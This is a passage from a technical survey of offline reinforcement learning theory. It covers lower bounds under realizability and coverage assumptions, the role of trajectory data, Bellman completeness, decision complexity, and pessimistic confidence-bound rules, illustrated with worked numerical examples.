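The cube root comes from the overlap between two random subsets. If each contains half of the intermediate states, they share about a quarter of them. The distance calculation raises to the power $n$ a quantity that exceeds 1 by an amount that grows with the departure from this expected overlap. The result stays bounded if the relative departure is at most of order $1/n$. Larger departures must be exponentially rare in $n$ because their contribution can be exponentially large. Both conditions hold once the number of states is of order $n^3$.

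For the chart with 40 entries, the theorem covers datasets of up to about 500 records. For a chart with 100 entries, it covers up to about 540 million, and this limit doubles with every three additional entries. Matches become common once $n$ is of order $\sqrt S$, so these particular problems require between $S^{1/3}$ and $\sqrt S$ records, up to constants.

An online learner would need only a few dozen episodes, because it could take action 2 repeatedly and see how often X follows. The same gap appears with linear features, because every Q-function is linear in $f_1$ and $f_2$. A fixed-horizon version needs only three steps. The ten-level construction of Wang, Foster and Kakade gives no useful bound with two features, because the base of its exponential, $d/2$, is then 1.

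### Data that a policy could produce

No policy could have produced the data in this construction, because at least half of the intermediate states are unreachable. Making the unplanted states easy to reach would not work, because policies would then often reach Z. Finite concentrability would then require the data to include records of Z, and a single one would be enough to determine the answer.

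In a second theorem, Foster and colleagues solve this problem by using several layers of intermediate states. Half the time, action 2 leads straight to X or Y. Otherwise it leads to layer 1 with probability 1/2, to layer 2 with probability 1/4 and so on, and it can reach both planted and unplanted states within a layer. Unplanted states lead to the planted states of the next layer or to Y, and only unplanted states in the last layer can lead to Z. With $L$ layers, every policy reaches Z with probability at most about $2^{-L}$, so Z needs to appear in the data only about that often.

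The table shows the numbers for three layers, leaving out a small adjustment for discounting.

| Layer | Type 1: planted share | Type 1: chance of X if planted | Type 2: planted share | Type 2: chance of X if planted | Share of the layer's records that end in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/24 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/15 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |

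The two types swap the values of the planted share and the chance of X. The product of these two values is therefore the same for both types, so the counts again can't be used to tell the types apart. The third layer is the same as in the earlier problem.

The over-coverage here is weaker. A policy that takes action 2 can arrive at any state of a layer on the next step, but on later steps it can reach only planted ones. The records come from the first two steps, so they mix both kinds of state. Learners that use fewer than a constant times

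$$\min\Big\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\;2^{C/32},\;2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\Big\}$$

records have at least a constant regret in some problem, where $C\ge64$ is the permitted concentrability. With $C=640$ and a horizon of 20, each of the last two terms is about a million. This bound is weaker than the first, because a small coefficient or a short horizon keeps it low however many states there are.

### Why the transitions have to be random

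The averages in the first construction are consistent with both candidate functions. In units of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, $f_1$ gives every intermediate state a value of 1/4 and gives X, Y and Z values of 1, 0 and 1/3 after one step of discounting. The average discounted value of the next state is then $\frac18\times1+\frac38\times\frac13=\frac14$, which matches the value of the intermediate states. For $f_2$, the discounted value of Z is 1 and every intermediate state has a value of 1/2. The average is then $\frac18+\frac38=\frac12$, which also matches. Each calculation gives the same result in both types.

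Checking the functions record by record also fails to distinguish the two types. In both, the mean squared gap between an intermediate state's value and the discounted value of its next state is about 0.10 for $f_1$ and 0.25 for $f_2$. A learner that chose the function with the smaller gap would always choose $f_1$, and so always take the wrong action in type 2.

With deterministic transitions, the second test would work. The next state would not be random, so $Q^\star$ would have a gap of exactly zero on every record. By concentrability, a function with a small gap on the data would also have a small gap on everything policies reach, and its greedy policy would be close to optimal. Foster and colleagues point out that the simplest method, minimizing the squared gap, therefore succeeds with only realizability and concentrability. The ten-level construction has deterministic transitions, so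 it could not have proved the conjecture. Text generation also has deterministic transitions, since adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

### Merging states that look alike

In a very large state space, the learner rarely sees the same state twice, so a natural approach is again to merge states when each candidate function gives them the same values. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) shows that the difficulty of evaluating a given policy depends on how well the data cover this merged process.

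Let $\phi$ and $\phi'$ be groups of merged states on successive steps, and let $\pi$ be a deterministic policy to be evaluated. The merged process moves between them with probability

$$\bar T(\phi'\mid\phi)=\frac{\sum_{s\in\phi}\mu(s,\pi(s))\,P(\phi'\mid s,\pi(s))}{\sum_{s\in\phi}\mu(s,\pi(s))},$$

which is the average over the states in $\phi$, weighted by how often they appear in the data with the policy's action. Aggregated concentrability is the largest ratio between the merged process's probability of visiting a set of groups and the data probability of those groups with the policy's actions. The definition ignores sets that the merged process visits with probability below $\varepsilon$.

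In the first construction, merging all intermediate states gives a process in which action 2 leads to Z with probability 3/8. No record starts from Z, so aggregated concentrability is infinite, although ordinary concentrability is at most 16. The aggregated coefficient can also be smaller than the ordinary one, since it is 1 if the functions give all states on each step the same values.

Jia and colleagues prove that evaluating a policy to accuracy $\varepsilon$ can require on the order of $\bar C/\varepsilon$ records, up to logarithms, where $\bar C$ is the aggregated coefficient. They also give an algorithm that needs on the order of

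$$\frac{\bar C\,H^6\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

Both bounds are for records of single transitions and a class that contains the evaluated policy's Q-function.

Jia and colleagues also criticise the second theorem of Foster and colleagues for using data from only the first two steps of an exploratory policy, since the proof depends on hiding all later steps. They require data from every step of one policy and find a simple process in which the two coefficients still differ exponentially. Each of its $H$ steps has three states, and the class does not distinguish states 1 and 2. The evaluated policy always takes action 1, which leads from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to state 3, where the process stays. The policy that collected the data almost always takes action 2, which leaves the state unchanged half the time and otherwise leads to state 3.

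With $H=20$, 47.5% of episodes start in state 1 and 2.5% in state 2. The evaluated policy is in state 3 from the third step on, so the other two states don't need good coverage after that, and ordinary concentrability is about 14,000. But most of the records in the merged group come from state 1, where action 1 leads to another state in the same group. The merged process therefore has a 9% chance of being in the group at the last step, while only about one in a million episodes in the data is there. This makes aggregated concentrability more than ten million, and it nearly doubles with each additional step.

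### Whole trajectories

So far each record has contained a single transition. With complete trajectories, the first construction would be trivial to solve, because every trajectory that begins with action 2 passes through a planted state and shows whether X follows. Foster and colleagues left open whether complete trajectories help in general.

Jia and colleagues prove that evaluating a policy can remain hard even when the data consist of whole trajectories. They do this by converting hard problems for single transitions into hard problems for trajectories. They replace each step except the last with $K$ copies. In all but the last copy, action 1 keeps the current state and action 2 replaces it with a fresh draw from the data distribution for that step. The evaluated policy always takes action 1, so the added copies do not change its value. The policy that collects the data picks each action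 with probability 1/2 in each of the first $K-1$ copies. With 21 copies, it completes a given step without a fresh draw only about once in a million trajectories. After a fresh draw, the state carries no information about what came before, so the trajectory is hardly more useful than separate transitions.

This conversion at most doubles the concentrability coefficient. If the horizon was $H$ before the copying, evaluation still takes $2^{\Omega(H)}$ trajectories, even with a coefficient of order $H^3$ and only two candidate functions. The hard problems are somewhat artificial because they require an action that resets the state at random. Jia and colleagues also did not extend their bounds to choosing a policy.

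Tkachuk and colleagues (2024) obtained a positive result for that task, in which the data cover all policies and every policy's Q-function is linear in $d$ known features. They define the range of a state as the largest difference that the choice of action there can make to the return, whatever policy follows. States with a small range make the task difficult. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then nothing, and another gives 0.5 and leads to a state worth 0.5. Both actions have a value of 1, so a feature map may assign them the same features. Linear functions of these features can then represent the Q-functions but not the rewards or the transitions, and a one-step backup may not be linear.

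The remedy is to skip such states. The learner adds up the rewards along a trajectory until it reaches a state where the action matters, then adds the estimated value of that state. With the low-range states skipped, the backup of any function is linear, so Bellman completeness holds. The method needs whole trajectories because it uses what followed each skipped state. The states to skip are not known in advance, so the learner considers all skipping rules of a certain form, each described by about $Hd^2$ numbers. It keeps the rules that give consistent estimates on the data and selects the one with the highest estimated return.

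In the first construction, every intermediate state has range zero. Skipping them connects action 2 directly to X or Y, which is the information the learner needs.

The 2024 result required on the order of $C^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, up to logarithms. Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, reduced this to $C^3H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$. They also showed that the same assumptions are enough to evaluate a policy if the learner knows the policy that collected the data, with a bound of order $C^5H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$. These bounds do not depend on the number of states, but they are large. With $C=4$, $H=3$, $d=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound for choosing a policy is about 110 million trajectories before constants and logarithms, although a few dozen are enough in the first construction.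 Neither paper gives a computationally efficient algorithm.

| Result | Task | Records | Q-functions in the class | Sample-efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | Choosing or evaluating | Single transitions | Every policy's | No |
| Jia and colleagues | Evaluating | Trajectories | The evaluated policy's | No |
| Tkachuk and colleagues (2024) | Choosing | Trajectories | Every policy's, linear | Yes |
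| Tkachuk and colleagues (2025) | Evaluating | Trajectories | Every policy's, linear | Yes |

The second result differs from the last two because it assumes that the function class contains the Q-function of every policy. Linearity alone does not explain the difference, because two candidate functions can always serve as two features. Coverage does not explain it either, because the hard example of Jia and colleagues has bounded concentrability for all policies.

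Linearity matters for large classes. We can treat any class of $N$ functions as linear with $N$ features, but the bound then grows with $N^3$ instead of $\ln N$. For a million functions, $N^3$ is $10^{18}$. The theorems of Foster and colleagues concern single transitions, so they do not settle whether trajectories help with large nonlinear classes.

### Stronger coverage or a complete class

A year before the conjecture was settled, Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, had found a stronger coverage condition under which realizability is enough. This condition, pushforward concentrability, requires that

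$$\frac{P(s'\mid s,a)}{\mu(s')}\le C_{\mathcal S}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mu(a\mid s)\ge\frac1{C_{\mathcal A}}$$

for all states and actions, including those that no policy reaches. The initial state distribution must satisfy the first inequality too.

Their algorithm is a tournament between pairs of candidate functions. For each pair $f$ and $f'$, it merges all state-action pairs on which both functions are nearly constant. It then averages the one-step backup of $f$ within each merged group and measures how far $f$ is from the result. The final choice is the function whose worst result over all opponents is smallest. $Q^\star$ does well against every opponent, since its backup equals itself and so does the average within each group. A wrong function must at some point face $Q^\star$, and that comparison exposes its error if the data cover the merged process. With $C=C_{\mathcal S}C_{\mathcal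 A}$, the algorithm keeps regret below a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the largest possible return with on the order of

$$\frac{C^2\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4(1-\gamma)^8}$$

records, up to logarithms. Halving the permitted regret therefore takes sixteen times as many records.

In the first construction, $f_1$ and $f_2$ both pass this test because they disagree about Z and the data contain no records from Z. Pushforward concentrability rules out this gap in the data. Z leads to itself with certainty, so its data probability must be at least $1/C_{\mathcal S}$. With $C_{\mathcal S}=16$, at least one record in 16 on average would show the reward in Z, and the first such record would identify the type.

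The condition restricts the environment as well as the data. If transitions are deterministic, every possible next state must have probability at least $1/C_{\mathcal S}$ in the data, so there can be at most $C_{\mathcal S}$ such states. Large state spaces can satisfy the condition when transitions are random enough. Suppose each transition first picks one of $k$ hidden categories, and the category alone determines the distribution of the next state. If the data distribution is the equal-weight average of these $k$ distributions, then $C_{\mathcal S}\le k$, however many states there are. Jia and colleagues prove that aggregated concentrability never exceeds the pushforward version, so their upper bound for evaluation also covers some problems where the pushforward condition fails.

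The other way to restore learning is to assume Bellman completeness, which makes ordinary all-policy concentrability sufficient. The two candidate functions in the first construction are far from complete. In a type 2 problem, the backup of $f_1$ is 1/2 in planted states and 1/6 in unplanted ones, in the same units as before, so a class that is complete for the whole family needs a different function for every possible planted subset. The logarithm of the size of that class is proportional to the number of states, and so is the number of records that Chen and Jiang's guarantee requires. Chen and Jiang had worried that a learner could use its knowledge of the family to build a complete class, but here that class is too large to help.

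Liu and colleagues prove that completeness is not enough when the data cover only the best policy, even if the data consist of whole trajectories.

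## When the value function is nearly known but the safe policy is not

Completeness is no longer enough when the data cover only the best policy. Liu and colleagues proved this in February 2026 with a class of just four candidate functions that is complete and contains $Q^\star$. In their problems, the learner can estimate the best policy's value almost perfectly and still not know which first action is safe.

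### Two first actions and a last step with one familiar action

Each problem has three steps. At the first step the learner chooses action $u$ or $v$. One of them gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2$ and leads to a random state in group A. The other gives a reward of 1 with probability $1/2+\Delta$ and leads to a random state in group B. Each group has $m$ states, and nothing about a state shows which group it belongs to. At the second step the only action gives no reward and leads from any state in group A to last state A, and from any state in group B to last state B. At the third step the learner chooses among three actions.

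| Last state | Reward for $x$ | Reward for $y$ | Reward for $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if $y$ is harmful | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| A, if $x$ is harmful | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, if $y$ is harmful | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| B, if $x$ is harmful | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The adversary chooses whether $u$ or $v$ leads to group B and whether $x$ or $y$ is harmful, which gives four families of problems. Each family contains one problem for every way of dividing the $2m$ middle states into two equal groups. In every problem, the best policy takes the higher-reward first action, reaches B and takes $z$, for a return of $3/2+\Delta$.

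In a hospital, $u$ and $v$ could be two drugs, $z$ the usual follow-up, and $x$ and $y$ two operations that the hospital has never performed. The doctors in the records chose $u$ and $v$ equally often and always finished with $z$. This gives $C^\star=2$, because half of the records at each step match what the best policy would visit. A real policy produced the data and every recorded state is reachable, so the data lack the over-coverage found in the problems of Foster and colleagues. All-policy concentrability is infinite because $x$ and $y$ never appear.

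Both last states have an optimal value of 1, so every middle state does too. The optimal Q-function depends only on which first action gives the higher reward and which last action is harmful, so four functions cover all the problems. The class of these four functions is also complete, because the backup of any candidate's last-step values is 1 in every middle state, and the backup of those middle values is the first reward plus 1, which is in the class.

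The records show that $z$ gives a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A. To use this, the learner has to find out whether $u$ or $v$ leads to B. It can compare the average rewards of $u$ and $v$, or look for a middle state that appears both as the result of a first action and as the start of a second-step record. With $2^{40}$ middle states and a million records of each step, it would find 0.9 such matches on average. Picking randomly between $x$ and $y$ in state A does not help, because the average reward is −0.5, while $z$ gives 0.

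### Why a tiny gap leads to a large loss

A learner that picks the wrong first action and then takes $z$ has a return of 1/2, so its regret is $1+\Delta$. Yet the wrong first action has a $Q^\star$ value of 3/2, only $\Delta$ below that of the right one. The 3/2 is the return under optimal play afterwards, which in state A means choosing correctly between $x$ and $y$. No record shows which is correct, so the learner cannot obtain that return.

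An ordinary bandit with the same two first-step rewards is much more forgiving.

| Gap $\Delta$ | First-step records needed to find the better-paying action with 95% probability | Regret of the wrong choice in a bandit | Regret of the wrong choice here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 270 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 27,000 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 million | 0.001 | 1.001 |
| 0 | No number is enough | 0 | 1 |

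In the bandit, a learner with a target regret of 0.1 can ignore the last three rows. Here it has to identify the right action no matter how small the gap is. When the gap is zero, both first actions are optimal, but the data cover only one of the two optimal policies.

With $n$ records of each step and $m\ge 4n^2$, Liu and colleagues show that the expected regret, averaged over the problems, is at least

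$$\frac{1+\Delta}{2}\Big(1-\frac{6n^2}{m}-4\sqrt n\,\Delta\Big).$$

This is 0.30 for $2^{40}$ middle states, $\Delta=0.001$ and 10,000 records of each step. A learner that picks the first action with the higher average reward would be right only 54% of the time and have a regret of about 0.46.

To get a bound for any smaller regret $\varepsilon$, they add an opening step that leads to the hard problem with probability $4\varepsilon$ and otherwise to a chain of states with no rewards and no choices. Overall regret of $\varepsilon$ then requires a regret of 1/4 inside the hard problem, and only a share $4\varepsilon$ of the data is of any use. The number of records needed is therefore at least of order

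$$\frac1\varepsilon\,\min\Big\{\sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}.$$

The gap can be anything from 0 to 1/4 and the number of states $S$ can be arbitrarily large, while the horizon, $C^\star$ and the size of the class stay fixed. No method can be sample-efficient under these assumptions. An earlier lower bound from 2022 supported the same conclusion, but only for a particular algorithm.

Whole trajectories would make this version trivial, since a single one shows where its first action leads. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the conversion of Jia and colleagues, which repeats the middle step and adds an action that redraws the state at random. A redraw costs 2 here, so the best policy never makes one. $C^\star$ is still at most 4, because the records at each step remain evenly spread over both groups. The number of trajectories needed is at least of order

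$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{poly}(H)}\,\min\Big\{2^H,\ \sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}.$$

Unlike the bound of Jia and colleagues, this one is about choosing a policy.

By contrast, Golowich and Moitra showed in 2024 that completeness and coverage of the best policy are enough when the class consists of all linear functions of known features. The four candidates could serve as features, but the resulting linear class would not be complete. The average of the two possible sets of last-step values has a maximum of 0 in state A and 1 in state B. Its backup is therefore 0 in group A and 1 in group B, and no linear combination of the four candidates separates the groups.

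### Estimating values and making a decision

Liu and colleagues conclude that a learner faces two separate difficulties. It must estimate the value function, then choose a policy that does well whichever of the remaining candidates is true. They call the second difficulty decision complexity.

Decision complexity is low in a one-step example with three actions, $x$, $y$ and $z$. Suppose the data leave two candidates, one giving these actions the values 1, 0 and 0.99 and the other giving them 0, 1 and 0.99. The learner does not know the value of $x$ or $y$, but choosing $z$ loses only 0.01 either way. Under a common form of pessimism, the learner picks the candidate whose best action has the lowest predicted return, then takes that action. The best action has a predicted return of 1 under both candidates, so the learner takes $x$ or $y$ and may get 0. The two-group construction has no such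 compromise, because every first action leads to a large loss in half of the problems.

The general statement starts from a confidence set, which contains the candidates that the data have not ruled out. Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of problems whose optimal Q-function is in the confidence set, and let $\pi_M$ be the best policy for problem $M$. For each candidate $f$, add up its average gap $f-\mathcal T_M f$ over the steps of $\pi_M$ and square the result, where $\mathcal T_M$ is the one-step backup in $M$. Call the largest of these squares $D_M$. Let $L_M(\rho)$ be the expected regret in $M$ of a policy drawn from a distribution $\rho$. The learner chooses $\rho$ to minimize the first term below, and if $M^\star$ is the true problem, its expected regret satisfies

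$$J(\pi^\star)-\mathbb E[J(\hat\pi)]\;\le\;\underbrace{\min_{\rho}\max_{M\in\mathcal M}\big\{L_M(\rho)-\lambda D_M\big\}}_{\text{decision complexity}}\;+\;\lambda\underbrace{D_{M^\star}}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

for any $\lambda>0$. The first term is a game in which an opponent picks the plausible problem where the learner's choice does worst, but pays a penalty if the candidates disagree with that problem along its best policy.

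In the construction, all four candidates are correct along the best policy's path except for an error of at most $\Delta$ at the first step. With $\Delta=0.01$, the estimation error is 0.0001, so the value function is nearly known. But every policy has an average regret of at least 0.505 over the four families, so the decision complexity is at least $0.505-0.0001\lambda$. This lower bound reaches zero at $\lambda=5{,}050$, but the second term is then 0.505, and the sum of the two terms is at least 0.505 for every $\lambda$.

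The penalty also makes the guarantee depend on coverage of the best policy alone. Suppose the better-paying first action led to state A and $x$ were the right choice there. The optimal Q-function would still be one of the four candidates, but the best policy would end with an action missing from the data. Some candidates assign that action a value of −2 instead of 1, so $D_M$ is at least 9 and the penalty is at least $9\lambda$. The learner can therefore mostly disregard this problem. If this problem is the true one, the estimation error is just as large and the guarantee is vacuous.

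Similar formulas exist for online learning, but they measure the disagreement along the learner's own policy. An online learner can run that policy and check a candidate's predictions, so one episode that begins with $u$ would solve the hard problem above. An offline learner cannot collect data from its own policy. It can only test predictions along the path of a policy that the dataset covers, so the offline penalty uses $\pi_M$.

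### Conditions that restore learning

A guarantee requires one condition that limits decision complexity and one that limits estimation error. Liu and colleagues give three conditions of each kind, and any of the nine pairs is sufficient. Earlier work had covered two of these pairs.

| Condition | Difficulty it addresses | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Action gap | Decision | Any candidate with a different best action must have a noticeable error |
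| Curved set of actions | Decision | The same for continuous actions, where nearby actions have nearly equal values |
| Regularization toward a reference policy | Decision | A unique best policy that changes only slightly when the values do |
| Bellman completeness | Estimation | A regression that removes the noise from random next states |
| Density-ratio class | Estimation | Weights that turn averages over the data into averages over the best policy |
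| Low Bellman rank with paired records | Estimation | Two independent records from the same policy, whose product estimates a squared average gap |

**Action gap.** Let $\Delta$ now be the smallest difference, over all states, between the best and second-best values of $Q^\star$. If another problem's best policy departs from $\pi^\star$ on some fraction of visits, following $\pi^\star$ there loses at most $H$ times that fraction. But $Q^\star$ must then disagree with that problem by at least $\Delta$ times the fraction, so a costly mistake comes with a visible disagreement. The decision complexity is at most

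$$\frac{H^2}{2\lambda\Delta^2}+\lambda D_{M^\star}.$$

The learner can set $\lambda$ without knowing the gap, whereas a 2022 guarantee by Chen and Jiang required either the gap's value or some extra online interaction. A gap of 0.001 still requires many samples, which the lower bound shows is unavoidable.

With continuous doses there is usually no gap, because a slightly different dose is almost as good. A gap is not needed if the loss grows at a known rate with distance from the best action. If actions are points on a circle and the reward is linear, the loss grows with the square of the distance. In that case, if completeness also holds, the bound requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ records, instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a fixed gap.

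**Regularization.** The learner's objective now subtracts $\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its policy and a reference policy at each step. If the reference is the recorded policy, which always ends with $z$, then choosing $x$ or $y$ incurs an infinite penalty. State A is then worth 0 and state B is worth 1, so any class that contains the regularized value function must separate the two groups. The small class in the hard problems no longer satisfies the assumption, so those problems are excluded.

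For a fixed $\alpha$, Liu and colleagues prove the first guarantee of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ in this setting, improving on the previous $1/\varepsilon^4$. The guarantee bounds regret on the regularized objective, and its constants are large. Regret is at most the square root of the estimation error times a factor that, for three steps, is about 1,100 with $\alpha=1$ and 98,000 with $\alpha=0.1$.

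**Density ratios.** The density ratio of a policy is $w^\pi(s,a)=d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$, whose maximum is the concentrability coefficient. Suppose the learner has a class $\mathcal W$ that contains the best policy's ratio. For each $w$ in the class it can average

$$w(s,a)\big(f(s,a)-r-\max_{a'}f(s',a')\big)$$

over the records and discard $f$ if the result is far from zero. With the correct $w$, this estimates the average gap of $f$ along the best policy. The gap is not squared, so the randomness of the next state averages out and the learner does not need completeness.

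In the hard construction, the best policy's density ratio is 2 in group B and 0 in group A. A density-ratio class for the whole family must contain a separate function for every division of the middle states into these groups. With $2^{40}$ middle states, the logarithm of the number of functions is about $7.6\times10^{11}$, and the error bound grows with that logarithm.

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, used such a class to dispense with both completeness and all-policy coverage. They assume one class that contains the optimal value function and another that contains the best policy's density ratio, both for a regularized version of the problem. If no density ratio exceeds $B$, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a regret of $\varepsilon$ on the original objective takes a number of records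 of order

$$\frac{B^6}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^6},$$

up to logarithms. Halving the regret takes 64 times as many records, and with $B=4$, a horizon of 10 and $\varepsilon=0.1$ the formula gives $4\times10^{15}$. This version of the theorem needs coverage of both the best policy and the regularized best policy. A variant that puts a cap on the ratios can compete with the best policy the data do cover.

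Zhan and colleagues also use an example to explain why they regularize. Two first actions are equally good, but one leads to a state from which the data contain no transitions. In that state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. Without regularization, their algorithm may choose the first action that leads there even with infinite data, because both first actions have the same optimal value. A more careful algorithm could detect this gap in the data. Liu and colleagues' construction prevents this by hiding the connection between the first action and the last state.

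**Paired records.** Bellman rank is low when a policy's average Bellman error for any candidate value function $f$ is the inner product of two low-dimensional vectors, one for the policy and one for $f$. Low Bellman rank is a standard condition for online learning, but Liu and colleagues prove that it helps offline learning only if the records come in pairs from the same randomly chosen policy and those policies cover the best policy's vector. If either requirement fails, the number of samples needed can be exponential in the horizon.

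### Lower bounds for other kinds of functions

Learners with density ratios can avoid lower bounds that assume only a class of Q-functions, and some other kind of function might also help them do so. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of General Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, look for lower bounds that cover many kinds at once. They start from the idea that a function class helps only by narrowing down which problems are possible. A learner with the full list of possible problems can calculate the value functions, density ratios or anything else for each one, so a class built from the list gives it no new information. A lower bound for learners with the list therefore also holds for learners with any such class.

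The list can't be too informative, because a pessimistic learner with a small class of complete models succeeds when the data cover the best policy. Mao and colleagues therefore give the learner models that are only partly correct. In their main construction, the first action leads to one of two groups of intermediate states. Every state in one group leads to a good end state half the time. In the other group, half of the states always lead to a good end state and half never do, and policies can reach only the ones that never do. In the data, both groups lead to a good end state half the time, so the learner cannot tell which group is which.

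The data satisfy every coverage condition discussed so far. All-policy concentrability is at most 16, both actions are equally common in every state, and no transition probability is more than 8 times the next state's share of the data. The learner is given two candidate Q-functions, one of which belongs to an optimal policy. Even so, for any number of records, there is a family of problems such that every learner has expected regret of at least $\gamma^2/8$ on at least one of them. With $\gamma=0.9$, that is 0.10, a quarter of the best possible return.

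This lower bound does not contradict the tournament of Xie and Jiang, which needs $Q^\star$ itself. The optimal policy in this construction never visits the good end state and would forgo the reward there, so its value is zero throughout the second group. $Q^\star$ differs between the states in that group that lead to the good end state and those that don't. The lower bound still holds if the learner also receives four candidate density ratios, one of which is correct for the optimal policy. Zhan and colleagues avoid the bound because their value class contains the optimal value function, which is correct even in states that the optimal policy never visits.

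Mao and colleagues argue from such results that algorithms generally need classes that contain a correct function for every policy they consider, and this can make sample bounds much larger. Suppose a class needs $e^{20}$ functions to be sure of including one target. A class with a target for each of $e^{20}$ policies might then need $e^{e^{20}}$ functions. Sample bounds grow with the logarithm of the class size, which would rise from 20 to about 485 million.

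Their second theorem includes $Q^\star$ in the class but weakens coverage. The bad end state now has an exit to a state that is missing from the data, where one of two actions gives a high reward and the learner does not know which. This makes all intermediate states equally valuable under $Q^\star$, as $x$ and $y$ do in the later construction of Liu and colleagues. Some policy has a concentrability of at most 32, but every learner falls short of it by at least $\gamma^2/16$ in some problem. However, this covered policy is not optimal, since it has value $7\gamma^2/8$ and the best policy, which uses the exit, has value $\gamma^2$. Liu and colleagues made the covered policy optimal by adding the small bonus $\Delta$ at the first step.

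Even with a large action gap, it is hard to compete with a covered policy that is not optimal. Liu and colleagues show this by changing the first-step rewards so that $u$ always has a mean reward of 0.6 and $v$ has a mean reward of 0.5. A few hundred records are enough to detect that difference, but it no longer indicates which action leads to state B. If $v$ does, the policy that takes $v$ and then $z$ earns 1.5, while a learner that takes $u$ and then $z$ earns 0.6.

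## What pessimism and regularization can guarantee

In a one-step problem, a learner can compete with any policy that the data cover, optimal or not. The standard pessimistic rule does this by choosing the action with the highest lower confidence bound, a number that the action's true mean reward very probably exceeds.

### Counts and penalties

Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse this rule for bandits. Let $N(a)$ be the number of records of action $a$, $\hat r(a)$ their average reward, and $|A|$ the number of actions. The learner picks the action with the largest

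$$\hat r(a)-b(a),\qquad b(a)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|A|/\delta)}{2N(a)}}.$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality ensures that every average is within its penalty $b(a)$ of the true mean, except with probability $\delta$. An action with no records gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1.

Suppose a hospital has 200 records of one-night stays, and its doctors have never used drug C. With $\delta=0.05$, the numbers might be as follows.

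| Treatment | True improvement rate | Records | Recorded rate | Penalty | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.5 | 140 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Drug B | 0.8 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Surgery | 0.6 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Drug C | Unknown | 0 | Set to 0 | 1 | −1 |

Surgery has the best recorded improvement rate only because nine of its ten patients happened to improve, which had about a 5% chance of happening. A learner that picks the treatment with the best average operates on everyone, while the pessimistic learner picks drug B.

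The penalty matters more when there are many rare actions. In the earlier problem with 10,000 records and twenty worse actions that appeared once each, one lucky record was enough to mislead a learner that picked the highest average. With 21 actions and $\delta=1/10{,}000$, the best action, which always pays 1/2, has a penalty of 0.025 and a lower confidence bound of 0.475. An action with one record has a penalty of 2.54, so its lower bound is at most −1.54, even with a reward of 1. A worse action would need at least 24 records to overtake the best one, even if every reward were 1.

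A larger dataset would also solve this particular problem. A million records would include each worse action about 100 times, so its average would be very unlikely to reach 1/2. But in the negative result of Rashidinejad and colleagues, the adversary chooses the problem after the dataset size is fixed, and can make the worse actions rare enough to appear about once. Choosing the action with the best average can therefore fail at any dataset size, even when the best action supplies more than 90% of the records.

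### Competing with whatever the data cover

The guarantee takes one line to prove. Let $\hat a$ be the action that the learner picks and $a$ any other action. If every average is within its penalty of the true mean, then

$$r(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(\hat a)-b(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat r(a)-b(a)\;\ge\;r(a)-2b(a).$$

The middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest lower confidence bound. The learner therefore falls short of $a$ by at most $2b(a)$, a bound that does not depend on the penalty of $\hat a$. Reward maximization failed because of the error on the chosen action, and this bound no longer contains that term.

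If $a$ makes up a share $1/C$ of $N$ records, the shortfall is at most about $\sqrt{2C\ln(2|A|/\delta)/N}$. For drug B, whose share is a quarter, this bound is 0.45 with 200 records and 0.045 with 20,000. When $a$ is the best action, $C=C^\star$, and the rate matches the lower bound for $C^\star\ge2$ up to a logarithmic factor. When the best action is missing from the data, the learner still does nearly as well as the best action that has many records.

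The pessimistic rule is not ideal when $C^\star$ is below 2, where picking the most common action has a better worst-case rate. The rule could imitate this with a very large penalty, since counts would then outweigh average rewards. But Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty gives the best rate at both $C^\star=1.5$ and $C^\star=6$. In contextual bandits with at least two states, a single penalty makes the rule optimal for every $C^\star$, up to logarithmic factors.

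In the untried-arm example, the pessimistic learner always chooses the familiar arm. This guarantees a return of 1/2, the highest possible worst-case return, but the learner never discovers whether the untried arm pays 1. Choosing between the arms with a fair coin toss halves the worst-case regret, to the lowest level possible, but the expected return falls to 1/4 if the untried arm pays nothing.

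### Optimism can have the same worst case

This difference underlies an argument against treating pessimism as the correct rule. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) study rules that rank actions by $\hat r(a)+\alpha/\sqrt{n_a}$, where $n_a$ is the number of records of $a$. A negative $\alpha$ gives pessimism, a positive one gives optimism, and zero gives the greedy rule, which picks the action with the highest average reward. They prove that every rule in this family with a moderate $\alpha$ has worst-case regret of order $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, up to logarithms, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest count, and that no rule of any kind can achieve a better order.

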